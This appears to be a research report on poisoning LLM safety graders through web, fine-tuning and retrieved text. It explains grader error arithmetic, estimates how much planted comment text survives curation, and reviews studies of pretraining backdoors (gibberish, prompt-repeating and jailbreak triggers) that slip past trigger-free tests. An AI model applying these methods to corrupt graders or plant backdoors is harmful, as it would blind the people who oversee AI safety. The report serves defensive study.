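# Poisoning automated safety graders through training data and retrieved text

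## What does an automated safety grader do, and where can planted text reach it?

An automated safety grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that reads the output of another language model, the candidate model, and marks it harmful or harmless or gives it a score. Developers rely on graders because people cannot read responses at the scale that testing requires. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) report that graders are used for benchmarking, automated red-teaming (software that searches for prompts that make a model misbehave) and live filtering in deployed products.

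A grader is also a trained model. It learned from text that other people wrote, much of it on the public web, and some graders also retrieve documents while grading. An outsider who can write some of that text might therefore be able to change the grades. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that poisoned graders. The rest comes from experiments on other language models, so applying it to graders is an inference.

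### From a harmful request to a published rate

Anthropic publishes a safety report with each release of its Claude models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the inputs and results of a typical evaluation. Testers send the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and it may comply, decline or steer the user elsewhere. The harmless response rate, the share of requests on which the response did not help with the harm, was 96.34% when testers reached the model directly and 98.54% when it had the standing instructions of the claude.ai app. The remaining 3.66% and 1.46% are the measured harm rates, the shares of responses that the grader marked harmful.

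The grader gives a verdict on each response before the rate is calculated. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents this step as R = P(X, C) when the grader is a language model. X is the response being graded. C is the context around it in the grader's prompt, which includes the instructions, the rubric (written criteria for what counts as harmful) and sometimes a few graded examples. P is the grader, and R is the label or score it returns. Rubrics differ by topic. In its tests of longer conversations, Anthropic uses a separate rubric for each risk area, so it warns readers not to compare scores across areas.

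A program then turns the grader's output into a label, which requires further choices. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of candidate models that look up documents before they respond, uses three graders. Google's ShieldGemma gives a probability of violation for each of four policies, and the benchmark converts these into an unsafe label if any of them exceeds 0.5. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard give a yes-or-no label directly. The benchmark records a response as unsafe when at least two of the three graders flag it, and reports the share of responses that are unsafe.

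### Types of grader and types of verdict

A developer can turn a general-purpose model into a grader with a prompt alone. The rubric exists only in the prompt, and the model's weights do not change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B this way to grade two smaller models' answers to exam questions.

A guard model, by contrast, is a grader that its developer has fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a recent family from Alibaba that adds a middle label, "controversial". Anyone who wants a single harm rate from Qwen3Guard must decide whether to count that label as safe or unsafe. One variant also checks text piece by piece while the candidate model is still writing.

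A safety grader can judge responses pointwise or pairwise. In pointwise grading, it gives a single response a score or label. The main safety figure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a pointwise "safe completion rate" on difficult conversations modelled on real use, where the grader checks whether each response breaks OpenAI's policies. In pairwise grading, it chooses the better of two responses to the same request. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes versions that also allow a tie or a finding that both responses are bad. Pairwise grading produces a win rate, which cannot replace a harm rate because the better of two harmful responses still wins. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses pairwise data from Chatbot Arena, a platform that compares models by human preference, but those comparisons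 concern general quality, not safety.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means placing text in a model's training data, or in documents it retrieves, to change its behaviour. The change may be general, as when a grader becomes more lenient towards every response on some subject. A routine accuracy test on that subject would have a fair chance of detecting it.

A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is in the input. The grader marks ordinary responses as it always did but returns the attacker's verdict when the trigger is present, so its owner can't detect the backdoor with a test set that lacks the trigger. Researchers measure a backdoor by the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's outcome, which this report calls the backdoor success rate. Most papers call it the attack success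 rate, but in jailbreak tests that phrase means the share of attacks that draw harmful output from the candidate model.

Poisoning also differs from an attack inside the response being graded. Eiras and colleagues tested graders on responses that carried extra text aimed at the grader. An attacker who does this must control the candidate model or its input, and never touches the grader's data.

### Three ways in

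Pretraining is a model's first training, on a huge corpus scraped mostly from the web. Post-training is the later, smaller training that turns the model into an assistant or a grader. Guard models are built from general models that have already been pretrained. For example, Meta derived Llama Guard 4 from the pretrained Llama 4 Scout (*AprielGuard*, 2025), then fine-tuned it to classify content.

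To use this route, an attacker must control the content of some public web pages when a crawler visits them. The text must then survive corpus curation, in which the developer extracts, filters, deduplicates and rewrites crawled pages before training. Anthropic, for example, runs its own crawler over public websites, excludes password-protected pages, and deduplicates and classifies its data. The attacker needs nobody's cooperation, but can't control which pages the developer keeps or how post-training changes the model. The planted text can also affect verdicts only indirectly, because the model learns to grade after this stage of training.

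Several graders can share the same underlying training data. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares guard models, Alibaba built both Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard on Qwen3, while NVIDIA built NemotronGuard on Llama 3.1, the same generation that Meta used for Llama Guard 3. Poisoned data in a shared base model could therefore affect several graders, including graders from different companies. A panel of graders built on different base models offers some protection. Under the two-of-three rule in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, one corrupted grader that always answered "safe" could change the verdict if the panel would otherwise have voted "unsafe" by two to one, but not if the vote would have been unanimous. This protection is weaker if all three base models were trained on the same web pages.

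To poison the **fine-tuning data**, an attacker must control some of the examples or labels from which the grader learns its task. They might contribute to a public dataset that the developer later adopts, work for a firm that supplies annotations, or tamper with the stored files. Developers normally use outside workers for this kind of work. Anthropic, for example, engages crowd workers through data platforms for preference selection and safety evaluation. This access is harder to get than control of a web page, but it is more direct, because each record pairs a text with a verdict and the grader learns the wrong verdict from a false record.

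An attacker also has to plant enough poisoned records to affect the grader. *TRACE* puts Qwen3Guard's training set at 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, so an attacker who needed to poison one per cent of it would have to plant 11,900 records. If a company fine-tuned its own grader on 5,000 examples, the attacker would need only 50. Prompted general-purpose graders skip this task-specific training, but their post-training data is open to the same kind of tampering.

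**Text retrieved at grading time.** Some graders search for documents, for instance to check a factual claim, and read them alongside the response. The retrieved text becomes part of C in the formula above. It does not change the grader's weights, and its effect ends when the document no longer appears in the results. The attacker must control at least one document in the collection the grader searches, and that document must rank high enough in the results for the grader's particular query. This attack cannot reach a grader that does not search. The usual measure of the attack's effect is the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes when only the surrounding context changes.

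Poisoning the documents a candidate model retrieves is different from poisoning the grader. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the candidate models fetch documents and the guard models vote on the responses. Poisoned documents in this setup can make the responses more harmful, but a sound grader would report that harm correctly.

### What grader errors do to the harm rate

A grader can err in two directions. The missed-harm rate, m, is the share of truly harmful responses that it marks safe (its false negative rate). The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless responses that it marks harmful. If h is the true harm rate, the measured harm rate r is, on average:

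r = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

The first term is the harm the grader catches, and the second is the harmless material it flags by mistake. Lee et al. and Fiedler both derive this relation for graders that mark answers correct or incorrect. Replacing "correct" with "harmful" gives the version here.

In an invented example, a candidate model produces 1,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. A grader with a missed-harm rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2% correctly flags 180 harmful responses and wrongly flags 16 of the 800 harmless ones, so the reported harm rate is 19.6%. If poisoning raises the missed-harm rate to 50%, the grader flags only 100 harmful responses and the same 16 harmless ones. The reported harm rate then falls by eight percentage points to 11.6%, even though the candidate model has not changed.

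The standard statistical remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which solves the formula for the true rate: h = (r − f) / (1 − m − f). The evaluator estimates m and f by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on a calibration sample. With the poisoned grader's real missed-harm rate of 50%, the correction converts the reported 11.6% back to the true 20%. But if the evaluator calibrated the grader before the poisoning, or on a sample without the trigger, and still believes that m is 10%, the correction returns 10.9%, and the evaluator may wrongly believe that the grader's errors have been corrected.

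As m rises further, the reported rate stops depending on the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case from a commercial setting, not a safety test. A grader of transaction agents that detected roughly a fifth of the known defect patterns reported no defects on one dataset. No correction can recover the true rate from that zero without fresh human labels.

Published harm rates for leading models are far below 20%, and small absolute errors matter more at such low rates. The published rate for Opus 5 is 3.66%. With invented error rates of m = 10% and f = 2%, the true harm rate would be about 1.9%, and false alarms would make up more than half of the published figure. If m then rose to 50%, the measured rate would fall by about three-quarters of a percentage point, to 2.9%. In the same table, Opus 5 and its predecessor Opus 4.8 are only 1.1 points apart. OpenAI acknowledges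 a harmless form of the same dependence. It advises against direct comparison with scores from earlier reports because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

### Why a one-sided failure is worse

Many readers use harm rates to decide which of two models is safer. A grader that is equally inaccurate on both models has a limited effect on that comparison. The table extends the invented example to two developers, A and B, with the false-alarm rate at 2% throughout. The true harm rate is 25% for A's model and 20% for B's.

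| Grader | Missed-harm rate on A | Missed-harm rate on B | Reported for A | Reported for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound on both | 10% | 10% | 24.0% | 19.6% |
| Fails on both | 50% | 50% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Fails on A only | 50% | 10% | 14.0% | 19.6% |

When the grader fails on both models, the gap shrinks from 4.4 points to 2.4, but A still correctly looks worse. Equal error rates multiply every true difference by 1 − m − f, so the order holds as long as that factor is positive. If the grader fails only on A, the order reverses, and A, the more harmful model, appears safer by more than five points.

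Reversals of this sort occur without any attacker. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged Qwen's answers much more reliably than Gemma 3's, and their raw verdicts put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points respectively. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both candidates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The graders were judging exam answers rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety verdicts.

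An attacker could use a backdoor to cause such a reversal on purpose, if the trigger were some feature that only one developer's outputs contain. The backdoor would also make it invalid to calibrate a grader once and reuse the result, because that works only when the grader's errors depend solely on whether a response is truly harmful. Fiedler recommends estimating the grader's error rates separately for each candidate model, which is the right check here too but requires a lot of labeling. At a true harm rate of 3%, a person must label about 1,000 of a model's responses to find 30 harmful ones. Thirty are enough to detect a missed-harm rate that has jumped from 10% to 50%, but too few to distinguish 10% from 20%.

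## Does text planted on the web get into pretraining data?

Some planted text reaches pretraining corpora, although curation removes most of it. Early research on poisoning assumed an attacker who could already edit the training data, and studied how the edits affected the model. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways an outsider could get data into a large public dataset.

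### Expired domains and timed edits

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images themselves, sometimes years after someone compiled the list, and by then some of the domains have expired and are for sale. Whoever buys such a domain controls what later users download from it. Carlini's team examined ten datasets and calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For $1,000, the share would have been between 0.02% and 0.79%, depending on the dataset. The team bought six domains to confirm that people were still downloading from them, but served an error message instead of images.

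They also tested whether so little poison would have an effect. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. One aim was to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, mark a chosen image as unsafe, and this worked more than 90% of the time. This is an early case of planted web data changing a safety verdict, though it caused false alarms rather than missed harm. The result does not carry over directly to graders, because the filter is an image classifier and not a language model.

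An attacker could also plant text by editing Wikipedia articles just before they are copied. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes full copies, which dataset builders use. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a copy keeps whatever was on the page when it was made, and in 2022 the copying followed a predictable schedule. From the edit histories, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have put text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Across the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

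Researchers searched two datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed, and found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. The only match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Both problems have partial fixes. Maintainers of an image dataset can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and downloaders can discard files that don't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. But harmless changes such as resizing also break the match, so the check discards many usable images. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched the originals. For Wikipedia, the proposal was to hold each copy for a day and apply editors' corrections before release, which would cut the vandalism in it to about a fifth.

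Neither fix works for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in open pretraining corpora, because it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors who would catch a malicious change. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, while Wikipedia accounts for 0.067%. An attacker who wants to reach most of such a corpus therefore needs to place text on ordinary web pages.

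### What each stage of curation removes

A crawler first fetches a page and stores it. Some sites keep crawlers out by making a request in a file called robots.txt, blocking the crawlers' network addresses or setting legal terms. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sent it, without running its scripts, so the archive lacks any content those scripts would load in a browser.

**Text extraction** turns the saved page into plain text. It is meant to keep the main content and discard menus, navigation links and other material that repeats across a site. Extraction tools differ in what they treat as main content, so only some keep the comments below an article.

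Heuristic filters then apply fixed rules to each document. In the Dolma 3 pipeline, these remove pages from blocklisted addresses, documents that are too short or too long, and text with unusual word lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. They target spam, lists, fragments of code and other unwanted text. Next, the language filter for an English corpus keeps a page only if a small classifier gives English a probability above 0.65 and the page contains at least two common function words.

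A quality classifier, which is a small model, then scores the remaining pages on how closely they resemble writing the developer considers good, such as encyclopedia articles or educational material. The developer keeps pages that score above a threshold, which varies by topic in Dolma 3. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, which would otherwise waste training time and make the model memorise them. In a newer step, rewriting, some developers use a language model to paraphrase noisy pages into cleaner prose.

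These steps improve the quality of the text, but none checks whether a statement is true or who wrote it. The filters also apply to whole documents, so a comment is kept or removed with the rest of its page.

### Comment sections: from 3.4% to 0.13%

Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections, where outsiders can add text to pages they do not own. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the probability that text planted in this way ends up in the finished corpus:

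P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The text is captured if it remains after crawling and extraction, and it is not filtered if the document passes every curation filter. Each probability applies only to documents that passed the previous step, so multiplying the three probabilities gives the overall rate.

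Graf's team estimated the first factor by scanning 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They estimated the other factors by simulating the attack. On saved copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with question-and-answer texts averaging 37.5 words, then ran the copies through Dolma 3's extraction tool and filters.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
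|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes heuristic filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and multiplying the rates for all the steps gives 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, a difference too small to affect any conclusion. Deduplication removed nothing further, probably because each planted comment was on a different page and the tool compared whole documents.

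The planted text had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference the team did not consider significant. The team also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using the pipeline's results as feedback, but survival did not rise significantly. An attacker therefore gains little by polishing a comment, and the filters offer little protection against a comment on a page that would have passed anyway.

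Several of these numbers would change for a real attacker. The 3.4% includes pages that display comments but don't accept new ones from strangers. An appendix to the paper lists 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429 (23%) had forms that anyone could use without an account. The main text uses a different sample with fewer pages in total, so the two figures can only be combined roughly. Doing so would lower the overall rate to about 0.03% for an attacker who never registers. Spam filters and moderators would lower it further. The team posted real comments only on its own test sites, where the default settings allowed anonymous posting.

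Other factors raise the estimate. An attacker could target well-written English sites that tend to pass the filters, rather than choosing pages at random. A developer who trains on many languages would not use the English filter, which removes about 60% of the pages that reach it. Graf's team also warn that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in a language with a small web presence.

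The paper notes that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, but the two percentages have different bases. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents in the corpus. The 0.13% also assumes that the attacker comments on every page that allows it, and a real campaign would reach only some of those pages.

### Why advertisements fail

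Graf's team ran the same analysis on automatically placed advertisements and found that their text never reaches the corpus. Advertising might otherwise be an easier route, since anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once and the site owners do not approve each advertisement. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. An automated auction fills the slot when a reader's browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl has already saved the page by then.

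Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the team revisited 10,000 of the pages with one of those. Most slots now held an advertisement, but 75.9% of them displayed it in a separate frame, which the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but a manual inspection found only topic links generated by Google and stray code, with nothing written by an advertiser. The finding does not cover sponsored articles, which publishers place in the page themselves. An attacker would have to negotiate those site by site.

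### Rewriting removes gibberish and keeps claims

Paraphrasing web pages removes some kinds of poison much more often than others. Graf's team planted four kinds of text in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters meant to make a model produce gibberish survived in 1.2% of 257 documents. Text that repeated an instruction word for word survived in 1.0% of 310. Of 300 documents with harmful exchanges and a trigger, 70.0% kept the harmful content but only 6.7% kept the trigger. Plain claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents.

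For graders, this suggests that rewriting protects better against a backdoor than against a general bias. A paraphrase tends to delete a trigger that is a meaningless string, but a faithful paraphrase should preserve an ordinary claim such as "this kind of request is harmless". Rewriting may not protect against triggers made of ordinary words or topics, which a paraphrase is less likely to drop. It protects against backdoors only if the developer trains on the rewritten pages instead of the originals.

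### Would 250 poisoned documents take 190,000 pages?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model they pretrained, while 100 were not. At the inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to plant text on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. Graf's team make a similar estimate of 100,000 to a million pages, and think automated commenting could produce that many.

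Most of those 190,000 pages would have no comment section, because the inclusion rate is calculated over all crawled pages. The attacker would post only on the 3.4% that do, or about 6,300 comments. In that respect, the attack requires less work than posting on all 190,000 pages.

The length of the documents, however, could make the attack harder. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), or 420,000 tokens in all. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. If the attack depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker would need 8,400 comments in the finished corpus instead of 250.

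| Assumption | Comments needed in the corpus | Comments posted | Crawled pages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each comment counts as one document | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| The same, posting only where no account is needed | 250 | 6,300 | 820,000 |
| Comments must match the total length of the 250 documents | 8,400 | 213,000 | 6.3 million |

Nobody knows which assumption is right. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not the amount of clean text they were mixed with, which favours the smaller estimates. But each of their documents was devoted to the poison, whereas a planted comment is a few lines at the bottom of somebody else's article.

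A more serious problem is that the two experiments used different kinds of text. The 250 documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger and contained long runs of random tokens. The comments that passed the Dolma 3 filters 5.5% of the time were fluent English. Random tokens might do much worse against filters that look for odd words and symbols, and Souly's team left data filtering to future work. If the developer also rewrote every page, an attacker would need about 80 times as many pages at a survival rate of 1.2%.

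The 190,000 figure therefore combines the survival rate of one kind of poison with the strength of another. No experiment has planted a backdoor using comment-length natural text that went through a full curation pipeline. Graf's team trained models on such text, but tested them for a shift in preference, not for a trigger. The calculation shows that a spammer might be able to carry out the attack, but it doesn't give a threshold that a developer could use to declare a corpus safe.

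### Planted pages in real crawls

All the comment injections were simulations, but evidence also comes from text that people have actually planted in protest against AI companies that scrape the web. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the output of three tools that website owners use against crawlers. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of generated pages. Poison Fountain supplies crawlers with text and code containing deliberate errors, intended to damage the models trained on them.

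The team searched Common Crawl for eight public addresses where Reddit users said such tools were running. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 distinct documents of tool output from three of the addresses: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a tarpit built by a blogger, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three addresses. The only independent Poison Fountain site among the eight did not appear in the archive.

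Zhang and colleagues then reproduced the curation pipelines of three open text corpora built from Common Crawl (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline) and ran about 2,000 documents of each kind through them. Poison Fountain supplied only 968 text documents.

| Text | Survives FineWeb | Survives C4 | Survives DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
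| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb's filters less often than ordinary English web pages did, and survived C4's about as often. Among ordinary pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Compared with all ordinary pages, the poisoned text survived both sets of filters more often, largely because only 28.1% of those pages were in English.

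The reasons for removal matter more than the rates. Most Poison Fountain text imitates technical documentation, and one formatting rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of its removals. Genuine documentation failed the same rule even more often, so the pipelines were detecting the format rather than the poison, and an attacker who wrote in a different format would avoid the rule. Format also determined whether the blogger's tarpit survived. When the team rebuilt it with text from their own generator, changing only the layout and surface features of the pages cut its survival under FineWeb from 91.9% to almost nothing.

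Learned quality classifiers did no better at recognising false content, since they score fluent, orderly prose highly whether or not it is true. Applied without the earlier filters, DCLM-baseline's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

Code was the most likely to survive curation. The pipeline of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Human annotators found defects in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code before curation and in 65.2% of what remained afterwards. However, StarCoder2 takes its code from repositories, not web pages, so this result would matter only if someone uploaded the poisoned code to a repository.

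The team found one page from the Nepenthes maze in the parts of FineWeb that came from two 2025 crawls, which contain more than 443 million documents. The page's timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second. The two crawls had captured 36 pages from the maze. The reproduced pipeline kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, so about one of the 36 would be expected to survive. This agreement is some evidence that reproduced pipelines give realistic rates, though one page is too few to establish this.

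That page is incoherent text meant to waste a crawler's time, and it could hardly influence a model. But its presence shows that text put on the web to hinder AI developers can get through real crawling and curation into a corpus that anyone can download. Zhang's team trained no models on the material, so they have no evidence of its effect on any model, including a grader.

In their measurements, 15.3% of ordinary Common Crawl pages survived the C4 pipeline and 0.2% survived DCLM-baseline, a difference of more than 70-fold. The final term in the HALFLIFE product could vary by a similar factor between developers. Graf's team tested only one pipeline, so 0.13% is best read as the rate for Dolma 3.

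### Which defences have evidence behind them

Graf's team propose three changes to curation but have tested none of them. The most direct is comment-aware extraction, in which the developer removes comments before filtering or filters them more strictly than other text. This would address the weakest point in the current pipeline, where 71.9% of planted comments survive extraction. It also looks practical, because WordPress was present on 85.2% of the pages with comments in the appendix sample, and software could recognise its layout. The developer would lose genuine discussion, some of which is useful training text. The change also wouldn't affect text on pages the attacker owns, such as a tarpit or a site on an expired domain.

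Provenance checks would give less weight to pages from sources that an outsider can easily write to, but someone has to decide which sources to trust. For a general web crawl, Carlini and colleagues call any such choice "ad-hoc at best". They suggest accepting a piece of information only if many different websites carry it, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. But a campaign of automated comments would do that, and could make a planted claim look like a consensus. Zhang's team recommend a narrower check, against addresses that people have publicly identified as serving poison. It would have caught all three of the addresses they found in Common Crawl, but this is weak evidence that the check works, because they found the addresses through such disclosures, and the check would miss an attacker who kept quiet.

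The remaining proposal is to compare successive snapshots of a page and flag the page if new comments have appeared. A search for expired-domain attacks provides some evidence on how this might work. Carlini's team compared the images in LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with those at the same addresses in April 2022, and 175 million had changed. They inspected a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious. Comments differ from images, but new comments on a live page are just as routine, and a filter that treated every change as suspicious would mostly discard harmless material. It would need another signal, such as similar comments appearing on many unrelated sites within a short time.

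Rewriting is the only measure discussed here that a published study has tested directly on planted text, with the mixed result described above. Developers might also ask a language model to check documents for errors. Zhang's team gave six models the instructions its human annotators had used to label Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the best model agreed with the human labels at 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92. Filters for fine-tuning data have a similar weakness, as most of those tested in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) detected no poisoned examples.

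Website owners could reduce the problem by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and removing repetitive comments. These measures would shrink the first factor in the HALFLIFE product for every developer. But website owners would have to do the work, not the developers who train the models, and nobody has measured how much these measures would lower the inclusion rate.

### What is known about closed laboratories

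Every survival rate above comes from an open pipeline, and neither Graf's team nor Zhang's tested a proprietary one. Zhang's team report that AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or store, so outsiders cannot search that data as they could search FineWeb, where the Nepenthes page was found. Anthropic's outline of its own curation is so general that it would fit pipelines as different as C4 and DCLM-baseline.

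Closed laboratories may filter much more strictly than the open projects, or may already use extraction tools that drop comments. They may also crawl more of the web, more often and with software that runs scripts, which would expose them to material that Common Crawl misses. Secrecy also hinders attackers, who can test a planted text against Dolma 3's published filters but not against a private system.

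Neither team tested the pipelines behind the base models of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. The evidence from open corpora makes it plausible that some planted text has reached the base models of today's graders, but it is not enough to estimate the rate for any of them.

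## How many planted documents create a hidden trigger, and does it last?

An attacker who gets text into a pretraining corpus still needs enough of it to change the model, and the change has to outlast post-training. As few as 250 documents have planted a backdoor, but it only made the models write gibberish, and the researchers did not check whether it would last through realistic post-training. Backdoors with a more specific purpose have taken far more text, and some disappeared as training went on. In all of these studies, researchers added the poison directly to the training data, so it never had to survive curation, and none of them tested a poisoned model as a grader.

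### How a model learns a rare association

In pretraining, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its loss, which for a single text is:

loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The loss is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Each prediction depends on the preceding text, so the model can learn to continue differently after a trigger without changing its other predictions. Clean documents without the trigger do little to prevent this, because they contain no examples of what normally follows it.

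Research on Gaperon, a family of English-French models, suggests how a trigger works inside a model. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining that make a model continue an English text in another language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a backdoor success rate of up to 99%. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the models' attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They compared the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten that most strongly encode the output language. Their overlap scores correspond to about three to six shared heads. They conclude that the backdoor reuses the model's existing language components rather than forming a new circuit.

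*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how the trigger works in the 8B model (8 billion parameters, the numbers set by training). Attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers read the trigger's tokens in order and combine them into one signal at the last of those tokens. By the final layer, the model handles this signal the same way it handles the signal from natural text in the other language.

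A model may therefore need few planted documents to learn a backdoor, since it only has to link the trigger to something it can already do. A grader can already answer "safe", so a trigger for that verdict might also need few. This is an inference from language switching, and a verdict may not work the same way inside a model.

### Why tests without the trigger miss it

Suppose a share q of the harmful items in a test set contain the trigger. If a grader's missed-harm rate is m₀ without the trigger and m₁ with it, the test measures:

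m = (1 − q)m₀ + q·m₁

A test set without the trigger (q = 0) measures only m₀, and including a few triggered items would do little to reveal the trigger's effect. For example, a hypothetical grader misses 10% of ordinary harmful responses and every triggered one. If one harmful item in 1,000 contains the trigger, the measured miss rate rises from 10% to 10.09%, a change too small to notice.

Tests of general ability don't reveal the backdoor either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared poisoned models with clean ones on five standard benchmarks. At the largest size tested, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%.

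A tester might try strings that resemble a suspected trigger, in case they also activate the backdoor. Souly and colleagues measured whether this happened with a phrase that made a model switch from English to German. Just after poisoning, similar phrases sometimes caused the switch too. Further training on clean text quickly removed these false activations, while the response to the real trigger weakened only slowly. Trying similar phrases would therefore have been most useful to a tester soon after poisoning, before the developer had finished training the model.

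### Gibberish survives post-training, a jailbreak does not

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (a different group from the one that tracked anti-crawler tools) were the first to follow poison from pretraining into a finished chatbot, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% (100 million tokens) were poisoned. They then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good example responses, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two responses. Both stages used clean data, including examples of safe behaviour.

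The team tested three backdoors, each in separate models. The poisoned documents were sample dialogues in the formats of five existing chatbots, none of which matched the format used in post-training.

The first backdoor made the model write gibberish. After both stages of post-training, triggered prompts still produced gibberish up to 100% of the time. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced it as rarely as clean ones. The second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. It also survived post-training, and in models with more than a billion parameters it leaked more text than a handwritten attack on clean models.

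The third was a jailbreak, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Using the guard model Llama Guard 2, the team found no consistent sign that poisoned models were less safe than clean ones. This was more reassuring than earlier research, which found that safety training failed to remove backdoors planted by fine-tuning. But the trigger often made the response incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the usual data, may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful response. A stronger model might learn the backdoor better, and we can't tell from this experiment whether safety training would then remove it.

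The team also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and its effect still clearly persisted through post-training at 0.001%, or one million tokens.

They considered 0.1% a realistic amount, partly because well-timed edits might reach 6.5% of Wikipedia. In a corpus that is 4.3% Wikipedia, that would be about 0.27% of the whole. In Dolma 3, where Wikipedia's share is far smaller, the same calculation gives about 0.004% of documents.

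### 250 documents at every size

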